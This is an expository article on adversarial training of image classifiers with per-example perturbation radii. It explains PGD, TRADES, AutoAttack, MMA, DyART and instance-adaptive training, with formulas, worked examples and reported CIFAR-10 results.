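# Adjusting perturbation strength for each example in adversarial training

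## Adversarial training with one radius for every example

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns from the altered images. The standard version lets the algorithm alter every training example by up to the same amount. Later methods set this limit separately for each example, because some images can be altered more than others without changing class.

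Adversarial training addresses *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that differ very little from ones the network classifies correctly but get a different label. A person often cannot see the difference. Most research on per-example methods measures it by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and the *perturbation radius* ε caps that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers quote the radius in units of 1/255 of the full range. At radius 8, each value may rise or fall by up to 8 levels.

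Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such changes. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 94.21% of unaltered test images (its *clean accuracy*), but only 0.02% under an attack of radius 8 (its *robust accuracy*).

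### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training task as a minimum over a maximum, and later work mostly starts from their formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The inner maximum is an attack that searches within the radius for the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss at the attacked image instead of the original. If training could make the loss small at the true maximum for every example, no perturbation within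 the radius would fool the network, whatever algorithm an attacker used to search for one.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation. The usual one is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves each value by α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained at radius 8 with seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within the radius. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. The older *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step of length ε. Networks trained with it at large radii overfitted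 to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and gained no robustness to PGD.

Each round of training therefore runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the results. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner search reaches the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. To check whether PGD was missing much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points on five images from each of two datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images for the same architecture with ordinary training.

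The loss function TRADES makes that price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups: images the network already gets wrong, and images it gets right that lie within ε of a place where its answer changes. TRADES has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

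The first term is the clean loss. The second penalises any change in the predicted probabilities f between the clean image x and the perturbed image x′. In practice this penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this form. The penalty does not use the label y, so the inner search maximises the change in the prediction, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

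Raising the weight 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. For a wide network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20 with a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with a weight of 6. Both the weight and ε are the same for every training example.

### Two meanings of "margin"

Papers on per-example methods use the word "margin" for two different quantities, and much confusion follows from running them together.

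One is a distance between inputs. The *boundary distance* of an example is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer:

$$d(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \ne y$$

The z's are the network's *logits*, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. An attack can give only an upper bound on this distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that every successful perturbation shows the boundary is no farther away than the size of that perturbation. If an attack fails, the boundary may be distant or the attack may have been weak.

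The other quantity is a difference between scores at a single input:

$$m(x') = \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x') - z_y(x')$$

The value m is negative when the answer is correct, zero at the decision boundary and positive beyond it. The *crossing margin* of a perturbed example is max(0, m), which is the amount by which the highest wrong-class score exceeds the true-class score, or zero if it doesn't.

Boundary distance and crossing margin refer to the same decision boundary but otherwise have little in common. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every decision unchanged. Boundary distances therefore stay the same, whereas multiplying by ten makes every crossing margin ten times larger. A limit of 8/255 on the input means the same thing for every network,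 but the strictness of a *margin threshold* ρ, which caps the crossing margin, depends on the scale of the network's scores and on whether the paper measures the margin in logits or probabilities.

### AutoAttack

Robust accuracy under PGD-20 is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since PGD can fail to find an adversarial perturbation when one exists. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten this bound without manual tuning. It consists of four attacks, and an example counts as robust only if all four fail.

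*APGD-CE* keeps PGD's cross-entropy loss but replaces its fixed step size with an adaptive one. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks progress at set points in its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. A momentum term carries over part of the previous move. The average gain over 43 models was modest, with APGD lowering robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single setting of PGD.

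*APGD-DLR* changes the loss as well. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Large logits are enough to cause this, even if the decisions are no more robust than before. The *difference of logits ratio* removes the scale by dividing one gap between scores by another:

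$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator, including its minus sign, is the score difference m. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

*FAB*, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a given radius. The size of the perturbation FAB finds is therefore an estimate of the example's distance to the decision boundary. FAB too goes through nine target classes.

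*Square Attack* uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help according to the network's output scores. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10. It is used to check for *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack and make the network look more robust than it is.

Combining attacks matters because each one can fail on models where another succeeds. Across 49 models, Croce and Hein found that APGD-CE left robust accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD-DLR. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, however, all four attacks together lowered robust accuracy only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The 2017 conjecture about PGD therefore held up fairly well for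 that kind of network but badly for some others.

AutoAttack is still the default test in 2026, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it that way in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) call it the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. For networks with random components, they use a second version of AutoAttack, which combines the two APGD attacks and averages each gradient over repeated runs.

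*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites findings that combined attacks such as AutoAttack still overestimate the robustness of defences built from several networks. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests a single radius and does not measure how close it came to the worst case. They assembled alternative sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models that had not been used to design it. They scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from any attack in their pool. The gains on this index were below one percentage point, and AutoAttack never scored under 98%. AutoAttack therefore seems hard to improve on by much for ℓ∞ robustness, which the per-example methods mainly target. The objection to a single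 radius matters more for these methods, because varying the training radius can improve robustness at small test radii and reduce it at large ones, and a score at radius 8 alone would not show this.

### Where one radius is too large or too small

Radius 8 is a convention, and images in a dataset differ in how far they can be changed before their class changes. Balaji and colleagues give the example of a bird in the CIFAR-10 training set with images of deer inside its radius-8 neighbourhood. If training made the network classify everything in that neighbourhood as a bird, the network would misclassify those deer at test time. Another training image, a deer, keeps its class well beyond radius 8. They argue that the standard radius is needlessly small for that image and leaves the network less robust around it than it could be.

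*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) isolates the first half of the argument in an artificial dataset. A straight boundary separates the two classes with a true margin, meaning distance, of 1.75 on each side, so the empty strip between them is 3.5 wide. Adversarial training at radius 1 needs a strip 2 wide, and it finds a nearly ideal boundary. Radius 4 would need a strip 8 wide, so the neighbourhoods of points from opposite classes overlap, and no classifier can give the same input two labels. Training can then reduce the average loss only by sacrificing some of the points, which visibly distorts the boundary.

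The demonstration is sound, but it uses a radius of 4, which is more than twice the true margin, and it doesn't show that radius 8 is too large for a significant share of real photographs. Balaji and colleagues support that claim with selected images rather than a count. The phrase "close to the boundary" also covers two cases. A photograph may be close to the network's boundary because the picture itself is ambiguous, and a smaller radius is then reasonable. Or the network may not yet have learned to handle a clear picture, and a smaller radius then removes the training pressure that would have moved the boundary. Attacks measure only the network's boundary, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

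Large radii do have a drawback on real images, though the cause seems to be different. Cheng and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 at three fixed radii and attacked each trained version at the smallest of the three. They give the radii as fractions of the pixel range, so 0.03 is a little under 8/255.

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at radius 0.01, training images | Robust accuracy at radius 0.01, test images |
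|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% |

The network trained at the largest radius still classified almost all the training images correctly, at least at this attack strength. Its accuracy dropped by almost four points on new images. So a large uniform radius can hurt accuracy even when it doesn't force the network to misclassify training images. The table does not establish that the radius should vary between examples, since a uniform radius of 0.01 also avoids the drop. But a small uniform radius gives less protection against stronger attacks. Balaji and colleagues trained networks at each fixed radius from 1 to 8 and found, as expected, that small radii gave better clean accuracy and worse robustness. The argument for per-example radii is that they might avoid this tradeoff.

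The table is also relevant to the secure images. Tests at radius 8 do not directly require a training image to withstand radius 15, so any benefit of training it that far would have to reach test images indirectly, through the weights they share. The wide gap between training and test images leaves room for such a benefit, but raising the radius for every image widened the gap. Experiments are needed to determine whether raising the radius only for the secure images does better.

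A small numerical example makes the choices easier to compare. Write r for the perturbation radius in units of 1/255, and take one *vulnerable* and one *secure* training example. Suppose that the strongest perturbation within radius r produces these score differences, the wrong class's logit minus the true class's:

$$m_{\text{vulnerable}}(r) = 0.2r - 1 \qquad\qquad m_{\text{secure}}(r) = 0.2r - 3$$

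The vulnerable example reaches the boundary at r = 5 and the secure one at r = 15.

| Radius r | Vulnerable: score difference | Vulnerable: crossing margin | Secure: score difference | Secure: crossing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 (test radius) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the test radius of 8, the network misclassifies the vulnerable example and classifies the secure one correctly. If there are only two classes, the true class has a probability of about 35% for the vulnerable example and 80% for the secure one, and the cross-entropy losses are 1.04 and 0.22. The vulnerable example therefore has the most influence on standard adversarial training at radius 8. Lowering the shared radius to 5 would bring the vulnerable example to the boundary and make the secure one even easier to classify. Raising it to 15 would bring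 the secure example to the boundary and push the vulnerable one far past it, where its true class would have a probability of 12%.

In a real network, the worst score difference never falls as the radius grows, but it may not rise linearly, and the curves for both examples shift with every weight update. Still, no shared radius puts both examples at the same point relative to the boundary. Per-example methods differ mainly in where they place each example relative to it.

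## Max-margin adversarial training

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, takes each correctly classified training example to the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away from there. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proposed it as a way to increase boundary distances directly, whereas standard adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed radius and may or may not increase them. The objective handles correct and incorrect examples separately:

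$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

S⁺ contains the examples the network currently classifies correctly, and S⁻ contains the rest. Each example in S⁺ contributes a hinge loss, which is d_max − d when its distance d to the decision boundary is below a chosen cap, d_max, and zero otherwise. An example in S⁻ has no distance to increase, so it contributes the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image, weighted by β.

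The vulnerable and secure examples from before have boundary distances of 5 and 15. If d_max is 12, the vulnerable example contributes 7 to the loss and the secure one contributes nothing. If d_max is 32, they contribute 27 and 17. An extra unit of distance then reduces the loss equally on either example, so below the cap MMA maximises the average distance without prioritising the vulnerable examples.

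### Why lowering the loss at the boundary increases the distance

The distance d is found by a search, and changing the weights changes which perturbations count as successful. Danskin's theorem does not cover this case because it needs a search region that does not depend on the weights, like the fixed-radius region in standard training. Proposition 2.1 of Ding and colleagues addresses this problem as follows.

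Let δ* be the shortest successful perturbation. At x + δ* the score difference m is exactly zero. Now change the weights slightly so that m becomes negative at that same point. The network classifies the point correctly again, so the boundary must have moved past it, and a perturbation has to grow a little to bring m back to zero. How much it has to grow depends on how steeply m rises with the perturbation. In symbols:

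$$\nabla_\theta d = -c\,\nabla_\theta m(x+\delta^*), \qquad c = \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\delta \|\delta^*\|,\; \nabla_\delta m \big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta m\|_2^2} > 0$$

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the remark below it gives the correct direction.) Gradient descent on the score difference at δ* is therefore gradient ascent on the distance. For the vulnerable example, m rises by 0.2 per unit of radius, so an update that lowers the whole curve by 0.2 moves the boundary from r = 5 to r = 6. On a curve half as steep, the same update would move it out by two units.

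The proposition assumes that δ* is unique and that the loss and the norm are both smooth. The ℓ∞ norm and most image networks are not smooth. For those, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some change of weights lowers the loss at δ* and that lowering this loss increases the distance, but they give no formula for the size of the increase.

In practice, MMA also replaces the score difference with a smoother quantity, because the gradient of the difference jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. The smooth version uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the wrong-class logits in place of the highest one. It reaches zero where the true class has a probability of exactly one half. This is the ordinary boundary when there are two classes, but with ten the true class usually still has the highest score at that point, so MMA tends to stop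 slightly short of the real boundary. The gradient of the smooth version points the same way as the gradient of the cross-entropy, and the training code minimises cross-entropy at the stopping point.

If the running example has two classes, both images have a cross-entropy of 0.69 at the point where MMA stops. At a shared radius of 8, the losses were 1.04 and 0.22.

### What a fixed radius does instead

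Theorem 3.1 applies the same reasoning to standard adversarial training. Suppose an update lowers an example's worst score difference within the radius ε from its previous value, m₀. Producing a score difference of m₀ then takes a perturbation at least as large as before. The effect on the boundary distance depends on whether ε falls short of the boundary or extends past it.

If ε equals the boundary distance, m₀ is zero. The perturbation that produces m₀ is then the shortest one that succeeds, and the boundary distance cannot decrease.

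If ε is smaller, as for the secure example at radius 8, m₀ is negative (−1.4). The perturbation needed to raise the loss to −1.4 is smaller than the one needed to raise it to zero, so it is a lower bound on the distance, and standard training increases this bound. The distance itself could still shrink from 15, but not below 8, because the update has brought the loss below −1.4 at every point within radius 8.

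If ε is larger than the margin, as for the vulnerable example at radius 8, m₀ is positive (0.6) and training raises only an upper bound on the margin. The margin itself can still shrink. Suppose the update changes the example's curve from 0.2r − 1 to 0.1r − 0.3. The score difference at radius 8 falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which counts as progress, but the boundary moves in from r = 5 to r = 3.

The theorem uses the score difference as the loss. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues get an approximate version that holds only for radii up to the smoothed boundary. This led them to predict that training with a large radius should work better if the radius starts small. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at a fixed radius of 24 ended with 10.90% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing. When they raised the radius linearly from 0 to 24 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), clean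 accuracy reached 58.36%. The result fits the theorem, but increasing the radius gradually could also help for other reasons.

### Searching for the boundary

MMA approximates δ*, which nobody can compute exactly, with a search that Ding and colleagues call *adaptive norm PGD*. The search first runs an ordinary ten-step PGD attack, with a radius equal to the distance it found for the same image in the previous epoch. It then keeps the perturbation's direction and changes only its length. If the attack succeeded, the boundary lies somewhere between zero and that length. If the attack failed, the search covers greater lengths, up to 1.05 times d_max. The search then runs ten rounds of bisection, each time testing the midpoint of the interval and keeping the half in which the score difference changes sign.

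Suppose that PGD starts at radius 8 for both running examples and d_max is 32. The vulnerable example is misclassified at 8, so the search tries 4 (score difference −0.2), then 6 (0.2), then 5, where the difference is zero. The secure example is still classified correctly at 8, so the search continues between 8 and 33.6. It tries 20.8, 14.4, 17.6, 16 and 15.2, approaching 15. The boundary part of the loss excludes any image whose crossing point lies beyond d_max until its distance drops back within d_max.

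Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training uses bisection to perturb each example until it reaches the decision boundary, but it has no setting for how far past the boundary to go. Later work also uses bisection, but to find a perturbation that crosses the boundary by a positive margin.

The running example gives each image a single curve, but a real image has a different curve in every direction. Bisection searches only along the direction that PGD picked, so it may miss a closer boundary in another direction. How closely the result matches the true boundary distance therefore depends on the PGD attack.

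### The flat loss surface

That dependence caused trouble in the first version of MMA, which computed the loss for correctly classified images only at the boundary. Ding and colleagues attacked 50 training images and 50 test images at radius 8, kept the attacks that failed, and measured the score difference at evenly spaced points between each original and its perturbed copy. The score difference changed much less along these paths than it did in a network trained with standard PGD at radius 8.

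The objective may explain this, because once an image is correct, the loss has no term that rewards a lower score difference at the image. The curves 0.2r − 1 and 0.02r − 0.1 both reach zero at r = 5 and have the same loss there, though the second has a tenth of the slope. On a nearly level surface, small irregularities can determine the direction of PGD's steps. The attack then misses the nearest crossing, the search overestimates the distance, and training uses the wrong point or drops the image altogether.

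Ding and colleagues responded by adding the ordinary loss on every clean image:

$$L_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{all}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,L_{\text{MMA}}$$

The clean term lowers the score difference at the image while the boundary stays in place, so the score difference changes more steeply between the two. Three pairs of weights were tried on CIFAR-10, and the best was used everywhere else.

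Their tests show the effect. They ran ten 100-step PGD attacks on each network from random starting points, half with cross-entropy and half with a loss based on the score difference. They also used *transfer attacks*, perturbations computed on one network and tried on another. The CIFAR-10 comparison had 32 networks, so each test image faced 320 attacks and counted as robust only if all failed. If transfer attacks succeed where direct ones fail, the direct attacks were too weak. The table gives results for both trained copies of each version with d_max = 32, tested at radius 8.

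| Version | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD only | Direct and transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary loss only, copy 1 | 86.11% | 53.70% | 46.31% | 7.39 |
| Boundary loss only, copy 2 | 86.36% | 56.02% | 47.12% | 8.90 |
| With clean loss, copy 1 | 84.36% | 50.20% | 47.18% | 3.02 |
| With clean loss, copy 2 | 84.76% | 48.23% | 45.95% | 2.28 |

The clean loss shrank the gap in both copies, which supports the diagnosis. Oddly, it also lowered clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the stronger training attacks, which shift the emphasis from clean images to robustness. The gain in actual robustness at radius 8 is doubtful, since one copy gained 0.9 points and the other lost 1.2. At radius 16, both copies gained at least two points.

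A gap of two or three points is still large next to the 0.02 points for standard training at radius 8. Ding and colleagues thought gradient masking was an unlikely cause, because a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images found nothing that PGD had missed. But a three-point gap is about three images in a hundred, so the check could easily have missed them. The transferred perturbations had also succeeded where direct PGD failed. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to lower the first copy's accuracy from 47.18% to 41.44%, and a differently designed attack in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reached 41.45%.

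### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a WideResNet-28-4, a fairly small wide network, and test radii from 4 to 32 in steps of 4. The table below shows some of the results under the full set of direct and transfer attacks. The number after each method is its training radius or, for MMA, d_max.

| Method | Clean | Radius 8 | Radius 16 | Average over eight radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 20.03% |
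| PGD, 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 23.21% |
| PGD, 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.83% |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 19.15% |
| MMA, 20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 21.65% |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 22.51% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 23.65% |

When tested at radius 8, MMA is no better than standard training at that radius, since the copy in the table leads by only 0.7 points, less than the difference between the two copies. MMA does better at larger radii. At radius 16, its accuracy is 18.91% against 12.33%, and it loses less than a point of clean accuracy. Standard training beats MMA there only with a training radius of 16 or 20, and either one lowers its clean accuracy by at least 16 points compared with training at radius 8. TRADES beats MMA at every test radius up to 12 and loses narrowly from 16 on. That comparison is less controlled, because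 Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training one under their own settings.

The better argument for MMA is that d_max needs little tuning. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while raising the radius in fixed-radius training from 8 to 24 stopped the network from learning at all. No network comes close to resisting perturbations of radius 32, but MMA can use 32 as a cap because it perturbs each image only as far as the boundary it finds.

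Ding and colleagues also tracked the distances of 500 training images in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall size of a perturbation rather than its largest single change. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a distance below 0.05 under standard training with a radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with a cap of 3.0. Standard training had pushed some of the other images well past 2.5. Theorem 3.1 would lead one to expect this pattern, in which the secure images gain distance while many of the vulnerable ones remain at small distances.

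However, a radius of 2.5 works poorly for standard training. On 1,000 test images, standard training at radius 1.0 reached an average distance of 1.01 with 83.8% clean accuracy, while MMA with a cap of 3.0 reached 1.09 with 81.2%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen radius gives standard training a similar tradeoff. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, standard training with a gradually increasing radius did as well as MMA under the ℓ∞ norm. Ding and colleagues suspect that such easy images don't need individual radii. These results mostly support using per-example distances to avoid searching for a good shared radius, and give much weaker support for the claim that they outperform one.

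### DyART

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) set out, among other things, to change the equal treatment of all distances below d_max. They began by measuring how the boundary moves during one step of standard adversarial training at radius 8. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean images and one adversarially, and used the FAB attack with 100 iterations to locate the nearest boundary point for each image in a batch. Among the correctly classified images with distances under 8, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was based on these same images. Xu and colleagues call this conflicting dynamics.

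Their method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), minimises a cost h that falls as the boundary distance grows. It rests on an exact gradient, which in the notation used here is:

$$\nabla_\theta\, h(d) = -\,\frac{h'(d)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat{x})\|_1}\;\nabla_\theta m(\hat{x})$$

Here x̂ is the nearest boundary point. Unlike Proposition 2.1, this result holds for the ℓ∞ norm. Under that norm, every pixel value that still affects the score difference at x̂ has changed by the full radius. One more unit of radius moves all of them together, so the score difference rises by the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the denominator. MMA's cross-entropy loss leaves out this denominator. Xu and colleagues object that MMA therefore does not properly follow the gradient of the distance, since two images equally far from the boundary but with different slopes should get different weights.

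The penalty is h(d) = exp(−αd)/α for distances below a cutoff, and zero beyond it. The exponential is steepest at small distances, so vulnerable images get more weight. DyART multiplies this penalty by a constant, 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and adds it to the ordinary loss on clean images.

The original FAB is too slow for training because each iteration needs a separate gradient for every class. DyART therefore uses a smoothed boundary much like MMA's, with a temperature setting that brings it closer to the real boundary. This requires only one gradient per iteration, as in PGD, and DyART runs 20 iterations. It discards the roughly 5% of boundary points that fail a quality check. Since a misclassified image has no boundary distance, training starts with ten epochs on clean images.

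On a WideResNet-28-10, DyART was slightly more robust at radius 8, with 54.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.20% for standard adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 85.55%, about the same as standard adversarial training and 2.6 points above TRADES. At radii 12 and 16, TRADES was ahead by almost a point.

The priority for vulnerable images probably doesn't explain DyART's lead over MMA either. With the published settings (α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255), the weight from the exponential falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff. In the running example, the vulnerable image would get about 12% more weight than the secure one. Xu and colleagues varied α on a version of the network with different normalisation layers. DyART scored 49.65% with α at 0, where every unit of distance counts the same, 49.60% with α at 5 and 50.03% with α at 8. On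 the same network, standard training scored 46.27% and MMA 38.61%. Most of the lead must come from something else, perhaps the slope coefficient, the better boundary search or the balance with the clean loss.

### Simpler margin methods under AutoAttack

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of DyART matter. They started from a simpler loss that Elsayed and colleagues published in 2018, which estimates the boundary distance from the clean image alone:

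$$d(x) \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_k(x)\|_1}$$

This is the gap between the true class y and the strongest wrong class k, divided by how fast the gap closes. It would be exact if the network were linear. Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with this loss, then with various parts of DyART added, and finally with the full DyART method. For each method, the table shows the network that did best under APGD-CE, tested at radius 8.

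| Method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With an initial period of clean training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With clean training first and exponential cost (weight 1,000) | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

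The defence in the third row looks strong under APGD-CE alone, but AutoAttack breaks it almost completely. Brooks and colleagues still conclude that clean training at the start and the exponential cost are beneficial. For the simple loss, only the APGD-CE column supports that conclusion.

A likely cause of the false robustness is a shortcut in the simple loss. To save computation, training treats the denominator of the estimated distance as a constant. Multiplying all the logits by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the estimated distance does not change. But with the denominator held constant, a larger gap between logits counts as a larger distance in each weight update, so the network can lower its loss by inflating its logits. Inflated logits can leave APGD-CE without a usable gradient. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the jump in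 APGD-CE accuracy when they raised the weight on the margin term from 25 to 1,000.

DyART's two scores are nearly equal, so its robustness at radius 8 appears genuine. However, its clean accuracy was more than 16 points lower than the ordinary network's. Its robustness was also sensitive to the training settings, and the DyART network with the best clean accuracy scored 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The comparison didn't include a network trained with standard PGD, so it is unclear whether DyART was worth its extra complexity on this architecture.

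Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's result to the exact gradient of the distance. The table has no variant of DyART with only that gradient removed, so the experiment does not isolate its effect. MMA is a counterexample, because it omits the slope coefficient and still kept 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, though on a different network. Where the loss is computed may matter more than the coefficient, because MMA and DyART both update the weights using a perturbed image at or near the boundary, while the simple loss uses only the clean image.

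## Radii stored for each example

MMA and DyART search for each image's decision boundary. Instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) and customized adversarial training (CAT) use a simpler approach. They store a radius for each training image and adjust it by a small step every time the image comes up, depending on whether an attack has just succeeded. The two methods differ in how a radius can fall, whether it can grow well beyond 8, and which label the network learns for the perturbed image.

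### Instance-adaptive adversarial training

Balaji and colleagues wanted each radius to be as large as possible without taking in images of another class. Nobody knows that radius in advance, so IAAT uses the network's own answers as a guide. Let e be the radius stored for an image and γ a fixed step. In each epoch IAAT does the following:

1. It runs PGD at radius e + γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the candidate radius is e + γ.
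2. Otherwise it runs PGD at e. If the network is correct there, the candidate is e.
3. If PGD succeeds at e too, the candidate is e − γ. IAAT does not attack the image at this smaller radius to check it.

The stored radius then moves only part of the way to the candidate:

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,e + \beta\,e_{\text{candidate}}$$

This smoothing limits how much one attack that succeeds or fails by chance can change the radius. With the CIFAR-10 settings, β = 0.1 and γ = 1.9, a radius changes by at most 0.19 per epoch. IAAT then runs one more PGD attack at the new radius to produce the training image, so it needs two or three attacks per image, while standard adversarial training needs one.

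The attack in step 1 tests a radius 1.9 units larger than the stored one, ten times as far as the stored radius can move in an epoch. A rising radius therefore stops up to 1.9 units short of the boundary, and a falling one stops as soon as PGD fails. While the boundary stays still, IAAT trains just inside it. If weight updates bring the boundary two units closer, the radius can take ten epochs to shrink enough. Until then, IAAT trains on the image with a radius that extends past the boundary, and it neither measures nor limits the crossing margin.

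Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation get the same treatment as in MMA: the network trains on the original image.

IAAT also needs a warm-up. An untrained network's predictions are random, so almost every attack succeeds and the radii shrink rapidly. To avoid this, training starts with a uniform radius of 8 for five epochs on a ResNet-18 and ten on a WideResNet-32-10, a much larger network. The table shows the effect of the warm-up. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps at radius 8. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

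| Dataset and network | Fixed radius 8 | IAAT | IAAT without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% | 89.62% / 38.08% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% / 44.84% | 91.34% / 46.54% | 92.62% / 41.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% | 68.34% / 13.30% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% / 25.49% | 68.80% / 24.36% | 75.48% / 13.71% |

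On the last network, skipping the warm-up lowers robust accuracy by more than ten points. This may be because the radii change slowly, so a radius that shrinks by five units early in training needs at least 26 epochs to recover. Either way, an image's final radius depends on how training proceeded as well as on the image itself.

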